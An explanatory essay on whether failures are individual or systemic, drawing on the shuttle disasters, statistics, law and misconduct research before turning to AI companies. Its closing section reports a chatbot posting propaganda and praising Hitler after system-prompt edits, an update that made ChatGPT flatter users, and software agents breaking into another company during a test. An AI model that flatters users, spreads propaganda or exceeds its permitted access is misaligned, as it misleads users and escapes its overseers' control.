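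NASA lost two space shuttles, each with a crew of seven. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight on 28 January 1986, after rubber O-ring seals failed in a booster rocket. Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, because foam from the fuel tank had hit its left wing during launch. By then, both NASA and the government that funded it had new leaders. Yet in both cases NASA had flown for years with a fault it knew about, and its managers had discounted engineers' concerns shortly before the disaster. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) concluded that the second accident was "not a random event" and traced it to the shuttle programme's history and management.

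The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the Challenger launch and found what she called the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually accept a departure from safety rules because nothing has yet gone wrong. According to NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), she also wrote most of the chapter of the Columbia report that compares the two accidents.

The process began when the seals eroded and the tank shed foam, which the design did not allow for. Engineers studied the first damage, judged that the shuttle could tolerate it and let the next flight go ahead. When that flight came back safely, they no longer treated similar damage as a warning, because it was now within their experience. Somewhat worse damage then looked like a small step beyond what they had already accepted. In October 2002 a large piece of foam hit one of the boosters. Managers set a deadline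 for dealing with the problem, but it fell after the next launch, and they then postponed it until after Columbia's flight.

Vaughan also described "structural secrecy", in which the layers of an organisation stop information from reaching the people who need it, even if nobody is trying to hide it. At NASA, staff had to shorten their risk assessments as these moved up through the reviews, so managers higher up knew less about the faults.

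*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) applies Vaughan's idea of normalized deviance to AI companies. It contrasts the idea with the "amoral calculator" model, in which managers knowingly weigh the costs and benefits of breaking a safety rule. On Vaughan's account, the people who approved the Challenger launch believed it was safe. An investigator who looks only for a decision someone knew was wrong may find none, because each approval seemed reasonable given the one before.

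The shuttle comparison is strong evidence, but it has limits. Vaughan had developed her theory before the Columbia disaster, so she may have been more alert to the similarities than to the differences. One difference is that engineers had documented their growing worry about the seals, but the board found no similar record about the foam. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that cases chosen because they ended in disaster can show how the drift happens but not how often it leads to disaster. NASA flew 87 missions between the two accidents without another major one.

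Recurrence may also reflect the danger of the work. Any organisation that launches people into space will probably lose some of them, so it is best compared with others doing the same job. Reason reports that in 1995 the risk of a passenger being in a fatal accident ranged from 1 in 11 million on the safest airlines to 1 in 260,000 on the most dangerous, a 42-fold difference. Airlines fly similar aircraft with similarly trained crews, and he attributes most of the difference to safety culture, but this is partly conjecture. Airlines also differ in wealth and in the airports they use, and fatal accidents are so rare that one crash can greatly change a small airline's record.

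### Would it have happened without this person?

In the removal test, an investigator asks whether the failure would still have happened without the person involved. If a tester is the only person at the company who invents results, removing that tester removes the invented results. But a release manager is not the cause of an untested model's launch if the company would have launched it whatever the manager did.

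The test gives the wrong answer when the fault was a failure to act. If the assistant bosun on the Herald of Free Enterprise had not been on board, the bow doors would still have been open, so the test makes him look irrelevant even though it was his job to close them. In such cases the investigator has to imagine that the person was there and did the job. If he had been awake and closed the doors, the ferry would not have sailed with them open.

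The test also gives the wrong answer when a failure has more causes than it needed. Suppose two managers both approve an untested model, and either signature is enough to release it. The model would be released even if one of them refused, so by this test neither is responsible. List rejected the same excuse for the seven directors who voted for a reckless launch, and his remedy works here too. Each signature was a necessary part of a set of conditions sufficient for the release, so both managers contributed to it.

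In other cases the counterfactual test picks out too many people. If the engineer who runs the weapons test had not fallen ill, nobody would have skipped it, but no one would blame the engineer for being ill. An investigator therefore needs to apply the counterfactual test to rules as well as to people. The company would not have released the model untested if it had trained a second tester, and the lack of one is a better starting point for the investigation than the engineer's illness.

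### One manager has twice the average

With enough records, an investigator can compare many people doing the same job. Suppose five launch managers at an AI company each run 20 launches, and in 15 of the 100 launches somebody skips a required safety check. One manager ran 6 of those 15 launches, twice the average, and the chief executive wants to dismiss her.

Statisticians distinguish common-cause variation, which the process itself produces, from special-cause variation, which comes from a particular person or event. Walter Shewhart, an American physicist and engineer, developed a chart for separating them in the 1920s. The calculation starts by assuming that every launch has the same 15% chance of a skip, whoever runs it, and that one skip does not make another more or less likely. It then works out how far the managers' totals would vary by luck:

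Expected skips per manager = 20 × 0.15 = 3

Standard deviation = √(20 × 0.15 × 0.85) ≈ 1.6

Upper limit = 3 + (3 × 1.6) ≈ 7.8

The standard deviation measures the typical distance from the average. By convention, a result more than three standard deviations from the average suggests a special cause. A total of 6 is well inside that limit, so the company has no good statistical evidence that this manager is worse than the others.

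Her record still looks suspicious, because a manager chosen in advance would have only a 6.7% chance of reaching 6. But the chief executive did not choose her in advance. He looked at all five managers and picked the worst. The chance that all five stay below 6 is 0.933 multiplied by itself five times, or about 71%. So even if the managers are equally careful, at least one of them will reach 6 about 29% of the time. (If exactly 15 skips fall at random among the 100 launches, the figure is about 23%.)

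Dismissing her may also seem to work. If her 6 skips were due to luck alone, her replacement will average 3, and the chief executive will conclude that he removed the problem. But the company will still skip the check in 15% of launches.

The American statistician W. Edwards Deming used to demonstrate this with a box of beads, a fifth of them red. Volunteers playing factory workers used a paddle to draw 50 beads at a time, and the red ones counted as defects. Deming praised those who drew few, scolded those who drew many and eventually "fired" the worst, although none of them had any control over the result. The only way to reduce the defects was to change the mix of beads in the box.

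A result inside the limit does not prove that the managers are equally careful. A manager who skips the check in 30% of launches in the long run, twice the average, has only a 23% chance of reaching 8 skips in 20 launches, so the chart would usually miss her. The company would need more data to detect any but very large differences. If all five managers are equally careful, there is still about a 3% chance that at least one will reach 8 and cause a false alarm.

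The calculation also assumes that all launches are equally difficult. Suppose instead that 80 of the 100 are ordinary launches, with a 10% chance of a skip, and 20 are rushed ones with a 35% chance. The expected total is still 15. But suppose the manager with 6 skips is the company's most experienced, so it gives her 12 of the rushed launches and divides the other 8 equally among her colleagues. Her expected total is then

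(12 × 0.35) + (8 × 0.10) = 5

while each colleague's is 2.5. She is only one skip above what her launches would lead anyone to expect. The company may be about to dismiss her for taking on the hardest work.

Adjusting for difficulty can also wrongly excuse an individual lapse. If an employee's launches are rushed because she always starts late, the rush is part of her own failure. The company needs to know why those launches were difficult before it makes allowances for them.

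The chart also doesn't show why the average is 15%. Five careless managers would look much the same on it as five careful managers struggling with an impossible form, because it compares the managers only with each other. The company would have to look at its hiring, its form or other companies' records to tell the two cases apart.

### What did the organisation do when it knew?

Investigators also ask when the organisation learned of a danger and how it responded. This resembles Peter French's principle that a company that learns it has caused harm and changes nothing becomes responsible for the original harm. Investigators can often answer this question from dated documents, whereas the substitution and removal tests require them to imagine a different past. A single lapse may surprise everyone, but if staff have reported the same problem several times and managers have left it alone, the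 organisation is partly responsible for the next case.

The Columbia records illustrate this. In January 2003, while the shuttle was in orbit, the chair of its management team wrote in an email that the earlier argument for flying with foam loss was "lousy". She had been at the meeting that accepted the argument and had not questioned it there. Engineers wanted images of the damaged wing. Managers turned down an initial request, partly because it had not gone through the proper channels. They asked engineers to show a "mandatory need" for the images but did not explain how to show it.

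Looking back at warnings can be unfair, however. Reason notes that NASA's reporting system for aviation received more than 30,000 reports in 1995. With that many, somebody can find a report that seems to predict almost any accident. The investigator should also check how many similar warnings came to nothing, and whether anyone could have recognised the important one at the time.

The test can even favour organisations that avoid finding out about problems. A company that encourages staff to report them will have more warnings on file than one where people are afraid to speak. At British Airways, the rate at which crews filed safety reports more than trebled between 1990 and 1995, while the number in the most serious categories fell by two-thirds between early 1993 and early 1995, so the increase in reporting was probably a good sign. An investigator therefore has to ask what an organisation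 could easily have discovered, as well as what it knew.

A visible response may not last. NASA made many changes after Challenger, but the board found that later managers had undone some of them. The extent of the changes also made people more confident that the shuttle was safe.

| Test | Evidence of a systemic failure | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | A comparable person would probably have done the same | Poor training can make someone fail it, and shared wrongdoing can make everyone pass |
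| Recurrence | The failure returns after the staff change | The work may simply be dangerous, and investigators may notice only the similarities |
| Removal | The failure would have happened without this person | It clears people who failed to act, or whose fault was one of several sufficient causes |
| Statistical variation | Everyone's results stay within the range that chance would produce | Small samples hide real differences, and some people get harder work |
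| Response | The organisation knew of the danger and left it alone | Warnings look clearer afterwards, and a company that never asks has few on file |

### Three official tests

The Macpherson report's definition of institutional racism starts with an organisation's collective failure to give people a proper service. This failure may show in processes, attitudes or behaviour that disadvantage ethnic minorities through unwitting prejudice, ignorance, thoughtlessness or racist stereotyping. The definition does not require proof that the organisation meant to discriminate.

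Others have defined institutional racism more narrowly. Legal Action Group's *It is vital to guard against the subtle dangers of unconscious prejudice* reports that an earlier judge, Lord Scarman, rejected the claim that Britain knowingly discriminated against black people as a matter of policy, but took seriously the suggestion that public bodies might do so unwittingly. In 2021 a government commission wanted to reserve the term for racism proven on a systemic level. Scarman's first definition requires investigators to find evidence of a deliberate policy, whereas Macpherson's lets them infer institutional racism from a pattern of poor service.

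Macpherson's definition is good at detecting unintended harm, but it does not identify the cause. It covers all three aspects that Fricker separates in *Can There Be Institutional Virtues?*, because a police force could meet it through its officers' own prejudices, a shared canteen culture or its procedures. Times Higher Education's *Blaming prejudice on the group could be a cop-out* raised the worry that the definition's emphasis on the collective might let individuals off. A force that accepted that it met the definition would still have to find out which officers, habits or rules to change.

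American law has a stricter test for local governments. An act of 1871 allows people to sue for violations of their constitutional rights. Some pregnant employees of New York City sued under it after the city forced them to take unpaid leave before they medically needed to. In *Monell v. New York City Dept. of Social Services* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that people can sue a local government under the act only if its "policy or custom" inflicted the injury, not merely because it employed the person who did wrong. A custom counts even if nobody wrote it down or approved it, as long as it is permanent and well settled.

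In Monell, the U.S. Supreme Court acknowledged that employers might prevent more accidents if they had to pay for every one, but it thought Congress had rejected that reasoning in 1871. The Court explained in 2010 that courts use Monell to identify which acts are a city's own.

The rule makes it difficult to infer a policy from one event. In a case the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1985, an Oklahoma City police officer had shot a man dead, and the trial judge had told the jury that it could infer inadequate training from a single, unusually excessive use of force. The Court overturned the verdict against the city. Four years later, in *City of Canton v. Harris*, it accepted that a city can be liable for failing to train its staff if the failure shows "deliberate indifference" to people's rights. The response test is relevant here because a city that knows its officers keep making the same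 mistake and still doesn't train them is more clearly indifferent.

Requiring a policy or custom protects taxpayers from paying for one officer's misconduct. It also means a victim may have no claim against the city after a single terrible event, especially if the city keeps poor records.

Australia's federal criminal code goes further for companies. Many crimes require intention, knowledge or recklessness. *12.3 Fault elements other than negligence*, from the Attorney-General's Department, explains that the code attributes these states to a company that authorised or permitted the offence, even tacitly. Prosecutors can prove authorisation or permission by showing that the directors or a senior manager were involved, that the company had a culture that "directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to non-compliance", or that it failed to maintain a culture requiring people to obey the law. "Corporate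 culture" includes attitudes, rules and practices, and may exist in only one part of the company. One relevant question is whether the employee who committed the offence reasonably expected a senior manager to approve.

If the last ten boxes on the release form had covered a legal requirement, the habit of ticking them unread might count as a custom under a rule like Monell's. It would fit the Australian definition of culture more easily, because a prosecutor could also cite what the company had failed to do. However, Monell concerns civil claims against local governments, while the Australian provision concerns convicting companies of crimes.

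Lawyers disagree about whether the Australian provision applies when no individual was at fault. Eric Colvin argues that the fault can lie in the company's culture even if no individual is at fault. The official guide accepts that this is possible but favours the view that at least one person must have acted with the required state of mind. Suppose a construction company neglects safety, and a crane driver breaks the safety rules and kills a colleague. The company may be guilty of manslaughter through negligence, but according to the guide, if its culture alone could establish intention, nothing would distinguish manslaughter from murder. In 2019 the government asked the Australian Law Reform Commission (2020) to review these rules, partly because they were so complex.

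### Does blaming the system excuse the people who designed it?

People chose the forty-box form, set the launch date and decided not to pay for a second tester. If an investigator blames only "the system", neither they nor the release manager are held responsible. Senior staff may prefer that conclusion because they design the systems and could otherwise be blamed.

The Columbia board insisted that individuals remain responsible for their actions, but said that resignations and transfers would not by themselves solve NASA's problems. It also criticised the review that approved each launch, because it thought that requiring everyone responsible to sign in effect made nobody accountable.

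The political philosopher Dennis Thompson calls this the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Thompson (1980) rejects two common solutions, blaming whoever is at the top and blaming the group as a whole, because both distort the idea of responsibility. He would instead ask how each person contributed and whether they acted knowingly and freely.

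Officials often excuse themselves by saying that someone else would have done the same, that they did not know, or that they had no choice. The first excuse uses the substitution test as a defence. The test is useful for deciding what to repair, but it does little to excuse a manager who knew that the box was false, because other people's willingness to lie does not make a lie acceptable.

The problem may be less severe than it seems. Braham and van Hees distinguish a responsibility void, in which nobody is responsible for the outcome, from fragmented responsibility, in which different people are responsible for different features of it. Responsibility for the skipped test looks fragmented. The manager is responsible for the false tick, the safety team for not pursuing the matter, and the form's designer for leaving no space for a result. None of them is responsible for the whole failure,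 but an investigator can still hold each to account for their part.

A designer can make the same excuses as everyone else. The White House and Congress had imposed tight budgets on NASA's managers, and an AI company's chief executive can point to competitors. It is fair to apply the substitution test to them too. If any chief executive facing the same competitors would have set the same launch date, the company's customers may need a regulator more than a new chief executive. But the excuse usually becomes weaker higher up, because senior people have more power to change their situation. The chief executive could have moved the launch, while the release manager could only refuse to sign.

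Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, proposes that organisations appoint overseers in advance to monitor their structure and change it when necessary. If the company had made someone responsible for the release form, that person would have to explain why it still had no space for results. The idea works only if overseers have the authority and money to make changes. Otherwise they will be blamed for failures they could not prevent.

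### Who draws the line?

Many airlines and hospitals try to balance individual and systemic responsibility with a "just culture". SKYbrary, an online library of aviation safety, defines this as a culture in which front-line staff are not punished for acts that fit their experience and training, but gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts are not tolerated. Its main purpose is to get people to report mistakes. James Reason rejected a completely blame-free culture because staff usually know which colleagues habitually break rules, and would not respect a system that never punished those colleagues.

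The American aviation authority draws such a line in its promise to pilots. A pilot who breaks a rule escapes a fine or suspension by reporting it to NASA's system within ten days, provided the violation was inadvertent, involved no crime or accident, and did not reveal a lack of competence. The authority must also have found no violation by that pilot in the previous five years. Reports rose from about 400 a month at the start to more than 2,000.

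An organisation can collect more reports without having fewer accidents. Reason describes a Swedish study in which an incident-reporting scheme produced more suggestions from workers but no significant fall in accidents. After the researchers trained people to recognise critical incidents, injuries became 56% less severe, though no less frequent.

The safety researcher Sidney Dekker (2009), in *Just culture*, objects that no natural line separates acceptable from culpable acts. He argues that people create the line through a social process, and that its position depends on context, language and history, so the important question is who has the power to draw it. He thinks that leaving that decision to courts alone can damage safety. In an interview with AHRQ PSNet, an American patient-safety website, he added that just culture in the United States had largely become a way to hold employees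 accountable.

Supporters of just culture can reasonably reply that ignoring people's choices would leave out part of the cause. David Marx, an engineer and lawyer who helped develop it, told AHRQ PSNet that managers can control both the system they design and the choices people make within it. However much the line depends on social context, ticking a box one knows to be false is plainly worse than misreading it.

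Dekker's point about power is harder to dismiss. If the executives who set the launch date also decide whether the release manager was reckless, they have an interest in blaming the manager. Reason's proposal to put the question to a "jury" of the person's peers would help, although peers have loyalties too. A panel of peers and outsiders that excludes anyone who designed the process would be better. The panel should also be free to examine the executives' decisions, since a just culture should apply to executives as well as front-line staff.

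Dekker also argues that people can be held accountable without being blamed. The third edition of his book *Just Culture* describes one approach in which an organisation asks which rule someone broke and what they should suffer for it, and a restorative approach in which it asks who was hurt, what they need and who should provide it. Under the restorative approach, the release manager might have to explain to the hospital what happened and help redesign the form. This would probably produce more information than a dismissal, but it would be less suitable for someone who had deliberately hidden the missing test and might do so again.

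### When both explanations are true

People often argue as if responsibility came in a fixed amount, so that any share given to the system must come off the individual's. Causes do not work like that. Suppose the chance of a skipped check depends on both the manager and the form:

| | Good form | Bad form |
|---|---|---|
| Careful manager | 1% | 10% |
| Careless manager | 5% | 40% |

A careless manager with a bad form skips the check 40% of the time. Replacing only the manager with a careful one would cut this by 30 percentage points, and replacing only the form with a good one would cut it by 35. These reductions add up to 65 points, more than the original 40. There is no correct way to say what percentage of the failure was the manager's fault, because most of it happens only when the manager is careless and the form is bad. Researchers who compare many employees and employers can estimate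 how much each matters on average, but that average doesn't show how much each contributed to a particular failure.

If the company can change only one thing, it should change the form, because that makes the larger difference and also helps every other manager. This does not excuse the careless manager, since blame depends on what the manager knew and could have done, and a bad form does not force anyone to be careless.

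Under an earlier guide from NHS Improvement, based partly on Reason's work, health-service managers in England were to check for signs of substance abuse, among other things, and follow the organisation's policy if they found any. The guide sensibly still required a wider investigation into whether the employer could have recognised the problem and dealt with it sooner.

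## What does research on misconduct say about bad individuals and bad organisations?

Researchers who compare misconduct across many employees and employers often call the individual and systemic explanations "bad apples" and "bad barrels". A bad apple is someone who would behave badly in most workplaces, and a bad barrel is a workplace that leads ordinary people to behave badly.

In 2010 Jennifer Kish-Gephart and her colleagues combined the results of more than 30 years of research on unethical choices at work. Besides bad individuals and bad organisations, they considered the "bad case", meaning features of the decision itself, such as how much harm it would do. All three helped to predict unethical choices. People who were willing to manipulate others tended to choose worse, as did people in workplaces where everyone looked after only themselves. Enforcing a code of conduct made a difference,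 but merely having one made no detectable difference. Several factors predicted unethical behaviour better than they predicted unethical intentions, so the researchers suggested that people often act badly on impulse, without weighing the costs and benefits.

The analysis covers many workplaces, but it mostly combines correlations. If people in selfish workplaces make worse choices, the workplace may have changed them or attracted people who were already inclined to make such choices.

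### Selection and influence

Selection means that bad organisations hire and keep bad people, and that honest staff may resign from a firm that cheats. Influence means that organisations change the people in them through colleagues' example, pay or supervision.

Suppose 15 of the 100 advisers at one brokerage have cheated a client, compared with 3 of the 100 at another, and the two firms swap all their staff. If selection explains the difference, the cheating will move with the staff to the second firm. If influence explains it, the first firm's new advisers will gradually cheat more. But they would also do so if the first firm's customers were easier to cheat, so the swap would not show exactly what was wrong with the first firm.

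More careful hiring can help if a firm has been recruiting people prone to misconduct, but if the firm itself corrupts its staff, it will corrupt their replacements too.

Researchers cannot order firms to swap staff, so they look for events that have a similar effect. Studying people who change jobs helps little, because an adviser who already intends to cheat may choose a firm that tolerates it. Events that change people's colleagues for reasons unrelated to their own honesty are more useful. In experiments, researchers can go further and assign treatments at random.

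### Advisers who reoffend and firms that rehire them

Financial advisers in the United States register with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers and publishes their disciplinary records. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2016), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, collected the records of all 1.2 million people who worked as registered advisers between 2005 and 2015. They counted only six of FINRA's 23 categories of entry as misconduct, including criminal offences, regulators' penalties and customer complaints that ended in a settlement or an award.

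In an average year, 0.6% of advisers received an entry for misconduct. About 7% had received at least one during their careers, and among those still working with such a record, 27% had two or more. Luck cannot explain so many repeat offenders. After an adviser's first offence, the data cover another 3.6 years on average. If every adviser had the same 0.6% chance of an offence each year, the share who reoffended would be

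1 − (0.994)^3.6 ≈ 0.02

or about 2%. Some advisers might still have worse records because they work for pushier firms or in places with more vulnerable customers. Egan and colleagues therefore compared advisers at the same firm, in the same county and in the same year. Those with a record were still about five times as likely to offend as the average adviser. Even nine years after an offence, an adviser had a 1.5% chance of a new one, two and a half times the usual rate.

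This is good evidence that individuals differ, though this is not true of every profession. About 1% of American doctors face a malpractice claim each year, similar to the rate for advisers, but more than half face one eventually.

Misconduct rates also differ between firms. Almost one in five advisers at Oppenheimer & Co. had a record of misconduct, compared with about one in 36 at USAA Financial Advisors. At firms where an owner or executive had a record, the rate of new misconduct was about 37% higher than the average. These differences persist from year to year, but they do not show whether firms influenced their advisers' conduct or hired advisers who were already more or less prone to misconduct. A firm that settles complaints quickly may also look worse than one that contests every complaint.

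Job changes after an offence give clearer evidence of selection. In the following year, 48% of offenders left their firm, compared with 19% of other advisers, but 44% of the offenders who left found another job in the industry within a year. They tended to join firms that already employed more advisers with misconduct records, and those firms were less likely to dismiss people for new offences.

Egan and colleagues suggest that some firms can hire offenders because their customers do not know how to check an adviser's record. Misconduct was more common at firms serving ordinary households and in counties with older and less educated populations. *Misconduct and market implications* (2026) points to another reason to hire offenders, which is that much of the money an adviser manages follows the adviser to a new firm. So a firm that dismisses a dishonest adviser protects its own customers,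 but the adviser may go on to harm customers at another firm.

### When firms merge

After the brokerage Stratton Oakmont was expelled from the industry, many of its advisers found jobs at other firms. *Is Fraud Contagious?* (Dimmock, Gerken and Graham, 2015) reports that their new colleagues soon began to commit similar frauds. The former Stratton Oakmont advisers seem to have influenced them, but the firms willing to hire these advisers may have been prone to fraud anyway.

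To separate the two explanations, Dimmock and colleagues studied 483 mergers between advisory firms from 1999 to 2011. Suppose a firm with offices in Atlanta and Boston buys a competitor with offices in the same cities. The firm's Atlanta advisers now share an office with people who have cheated clients, while its Boston advisers have new colleagues with no such history. Neither group chose its new colleagues. Both groups also work for the same firm and went through the same merger, so the firm's pay scheme and its reasons for merging cannot explain a difference in misconduct between them.

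In the published version of the study, Dimmock and colleagues found that advisers were 37% more likely to commit misconduct if their new colleagues had a history of it. In the earlier draft, 1.8% of the advisers committed fraud in the three years after a merger. A 37% increase would raise that rate to about 2.5%, so the great majority of advisers with such colleagues stayed honest, or at least avoided substantiated complaints.

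The draft also tested several rival explanations. When a computer randomly assigned advisers to branches 5,000 times, the estimates clustered around zero. The real estimate was more than seven standard deviations above their average, which suggests the result was not a quirk of the data. The result stayed much the same when supervisors were left out, so lax branch supervisors did not explain it. If a branch's weak internal controls were the explanation, the effect should have been stronger for advisers from the acquired firm, because they usually move into the buyer's offices, but it was about as strong for the buyer's own advisers.

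Dimmock and Gerken (2018), in *How One Bad Employee Can Corrupt a Whole Team*, estimate that each case of misconduct leads to another 0.59 cases among colleagues. They add that honest colleagues rarely seem to reform dishonest ones.

The merger study is the strongest evidence here that influence is real, but it covers only one kind of influence. It compares branches of the same firm, so it cannot show how much the things those branches share matter, including sales targets, bonuses and orders from head office. These are much of what people mean by a bad organisation. Mergers may also reduce misconduct if the combined firm monitors its staff better, a possibility that Yimfor and Tookes set out in *Misconduct Synergies from Mergers*.

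### Reminding bankers that they are bankers

Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014), in *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry*, tested whether banking culture influences employees' honesty. They randomly assigned 128 employees of a large international bank to two groups. One group answered questions about their work at the bank, to make them think of themselves as bankers, and the other answered questions unrelated to work. Everyone then tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results, knowing that each winning toss could be worth $20. The researchers could not tell whether any particular person had lied, but an honest group should report winning about half its tosses.

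Bankers who had been thinking about work reported winning 58.2% of their tosses, compared with 51.6% for those who had not. If the bankers who had been thinking about work actually won half their tosses and lied only about losses, they lied about roughly 16% of their losses, because 50 + (0.16 × 50) = 58. If everyone had reported honestly, a gap this large between two groups of this size would occur about one time in fifty.

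Scientific American's *Banking Culture Primes People to Cheat* quotes Maréchal on whether banking makes people more dishonest or attracts people who are already dishonest. Selection cannot easily explain the gap, because everyone in both groups had chosen to work at the same bank. Cohn and colleagues found no similar effect among students or employees in other industries, and concluded that the business culture of banking undermines honesty. Stöckl (2015), in *Dishonest or professional behavior?*, replied that the data could also mean that the reminder brought out the bankers' ideas of how people expect bankers to behave. Those ideas need not have come from their employer.

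*Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty* (Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo, 2019) repeated the test with other bankers. Those who had been thinking about their work were not significantly more dishonest than the rest. FORRT's database of repeated studies classifies this as a failed replication in its entry *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry*.

One reason may be that banks could refuse to take part. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation* reports that researchers approached 27 institutions, 14 of them investment banks, and that only two commercial banks agreed. Many of the others worried about what the study might find. Rahwan and colleagues suspect that only banks with a sound culture said yes. Cohn and his co-authors also thought banks with a history of misconduct were less likely to participate, and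 added that the bank they studied had been involved in trading and investment.

The two studies are compatible if some banks have a dishonest culture and others do not. But the experimental evidence for such a culture would then come from 128 people at one bank, which is too little to support the general claim that banking makes people dishonest.

### Removing the worst police officers

A common estimate in the United States is that 2% of police officers account for about half of all known misconduct. Chalfin and Kaplan (2020), in *How Many Complaints Against Police Officers Can Be Abated*, explain why replacing those officers would not halve a police force's misconduct.

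If a police force has 1,000 officers who all behave equally well, and 100 complaints in a year fall on them at random, only about 95 officers will have any complaints, because some will get two or more. Fewer than 10% of officers will then account for every complaint, but only because there are many more officers than complaints. If the force replaced all 95 with officers just like the others, it should still expect 100 complaints the next year.

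Chance explains part of the concentration of force complaints among Chicago police officers. Over five years, 11,283 officers received about 16,000 complaints, 16% of them about the use of force. The 2% of officers with the most force complaints accounted for 26% of those complaints. When Chalfin and Kaplan distributed the same number of complaints at random, the top 2% still accounted for 18%. Officers in the top 2% had about 17 times as many force complaints each as other officers in the real data, and 11 times as many in the random version. Complaints were therefore more concentrated than chance would produce, but the real ratio was only about 1.6 times the random one.

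A police chief also has to identify the worst officers before they do most of the harm. Chalfin and Kaplan ranked officers hired between 2000 and 2007 by the complaints they received in their first 18 months, when they were on probation. They estimated that replacing the 2% with the most complaints with officers from the middle of the ranking would have prevented only 2% of force complaints over the next ten years. In a press release on the published study, the American Society of Criminology (2021) puts the reduction from replacing the top 10% at 6.1%, or 16% if the department waited five years before choosing whom to replace. In practice, Chicago was dismissing about 0.2% of its officers a year.

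Early complaints predict later ones, but replacing the officers who receive them has a small effect because their replacements receive complaints too. Nearly half of the officers in the top 2% for force complaints during probation were in the top 20% afterwards. An officer at the 90th percentile during probation received 2.76 complaints over the following ten years, compared with 1.67 for an officer in the middle, so replacing the first with the second would prevent about one complaint in a decade.

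Complaints are an imperfect measure of misconduct, because many are unjustified and much misconduct goes unreported. Officers who patrol dangerous areas or make more arrests may also attract more complaints without behaving any worse. The study did not adjust for where officers worked. If they stayed in similar postings, their future complaints would be more predictable than their conduct, and the study would overstate what removing officers could achieve. On the other hand, the analysis included only officers who were still in the force in 2017, so it left out any who had already been dismissed for bad conduct.

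Another study of Chicago is consistent with Chalfin and Kaplan, although it seems to contradict them. According to a research summary from the American Economic Association, the 1% of officers with the most allegations against them generated almost five times as many payouts in civil-rights lawsuits, and four times the total damages. Replacing these 120 officers with average ones would have saved the city more than $6 million between 2009 and 2014. That is worth doing, but if those officers cost four times as much as the average officer, then 1% of the force caused about 4% of the damages, and replacing them would have saved about 3%.

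Removing officers could have a larger effect than the simulation estimates if misconduct spreads, because the simulation counts only complaints against the removed officers and their replacements. If each case in Chicago led to another 0.59 among colleagues, as among financial advisers, preventing 6% of complaints directly would prevent nearly 10% in total. This is only an illustration, because police work is different from financial advice. Chalfin and Kaplan expect a larger effect from systems that warn supervisors about problem officers if these also deter other officers or change the department's culture.

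### How far this carries over to AI companies

Misconduct by financial advisers and police officers is unusually easy to study because there are many of them, complaints from customers and citizens produce thousands of cases, and the records name the individuals. None of this is true of the people who test AI models and approve their release.

Detecting an effect as small as the one in the merger study takes a large sample. Suppose an AI company wanted to know whether working with careless colleagues makes its staff more careless, and the true effect was the same as for advisers, an increase from 1.8% to about 2.5% over three years. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual level of statistical significance, the company would need about 7,400 people in each of two groups. A safety team of 50 people would be too small to answer the question in any reasonable time.

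Rare incidents also make it easy to see bad apples where there are none. Chalfin and Kaplan give the example of five serious complaints in a city with 1,000 officers. Even if the complaints fall at random, there is about a 99% chance that five different officers, or 0.5% of the force, will account for all of them. A company with 1,000 employees and five serious incidents could see the same pattern and wrongly conclude that it had five bad employees.

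The misconduct also differs. An adviser who talks a widow into an unsuitable investment usually acts alone and earns a commission. Releasing a model takes many people, and someone who skips a safety check may gain only a little free time. Given these differences, we shouldn't assume that the 37% and 0.59 figures apply to AI companies.

The reasoning in this research applies to AI companies better than the numbers do. A company that dismisses someone after an incident should ask, as with the Chicago police, how much better the replacement is likely to be. A company that hires a whole team from a competitor with poor safety habits has some reason to watch the people who will work beside that team. If the AI companies that let researchers in are the ones with the least to hide, a reassuring study of them shows little about the rest, as Rahwan's two banks illustrate.

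Companies could learn more by studying small failures, which are much more common than serious ones. Staff might skip a minor check in 15% of launches, for example, and working with careless colleagues might raise this by the same 37%, to about 21%. The company would then need only about 740 launches in each group to have the same chance of detecting the difference. It would need more if a few managers ran most of the launches, because launches by one manager tend to turn out alike. The company could also decide at random which staff work together. Outsiders would need its internal logs to do a similar study. Without them, they mostly have to rely on accounts of individual incidents, which don't allow a statistical comparison that could separate the effects of the people from those of the company.

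## Which recent failures at AI companies were systemic?

Three failures at AI companies since the start of 2025 are publicly documented, mostly in the companies' own explanations, in enough detail to apply the tests investigators use elsewhere. xAI's chatbot repeatedly posted political abuse and propaganda, an OpenAI update made ChatGPT flatter its users, and OpenAI's software agents broke into another company during a test.

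### Grok's three explanations

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, runs a chatbot called Grok that answers people publicly on Musk's social network, X. Like other chatbots, Grok follows a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the company places before each conversation. Anyone who can edit the prompt can change how Grok answers everybody.

In February 2025, users found an instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said that a former OpenAI employee who had not yet absorbed xAI's culture had added it without asking anyone. On 14 May, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the prompt and said that whoever made it had bypassed the company's review process. On 8 July, Grok praised Adolf Hitler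 and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed a software update, live for 16 hours, that had restored old instructions for Grok to reflect the tone of the posts it was answering and not to be afraid of offending politically correct people.

The substitution test suggests that the first two failures were individual lapses, since most employees would not slip a political instruction into the prompt without permission. But xAI also had no effective barrier against the few who would. Suppose 50 employees can edit a prompt, and each has a 1% chance of making a reckless edit in a given year. The chance of at least one such edit is

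1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39

or about 39%, although nearly everyone is careful. If a second person has to approve each edit and stops nine reckless ones out of ten, the chance falls to about 5%. A company that depends on every employee behaving well should therefore expect a failure sooner or later, whoever turns out to be responsible for it.

The response test also counts against xAI. By February it knew that one employee acting alone could change Grok's prompt. It did not announce extra checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without review until after the May failure, when it also announced a 24-hour monitoring team and began publishing Grok's prompts.

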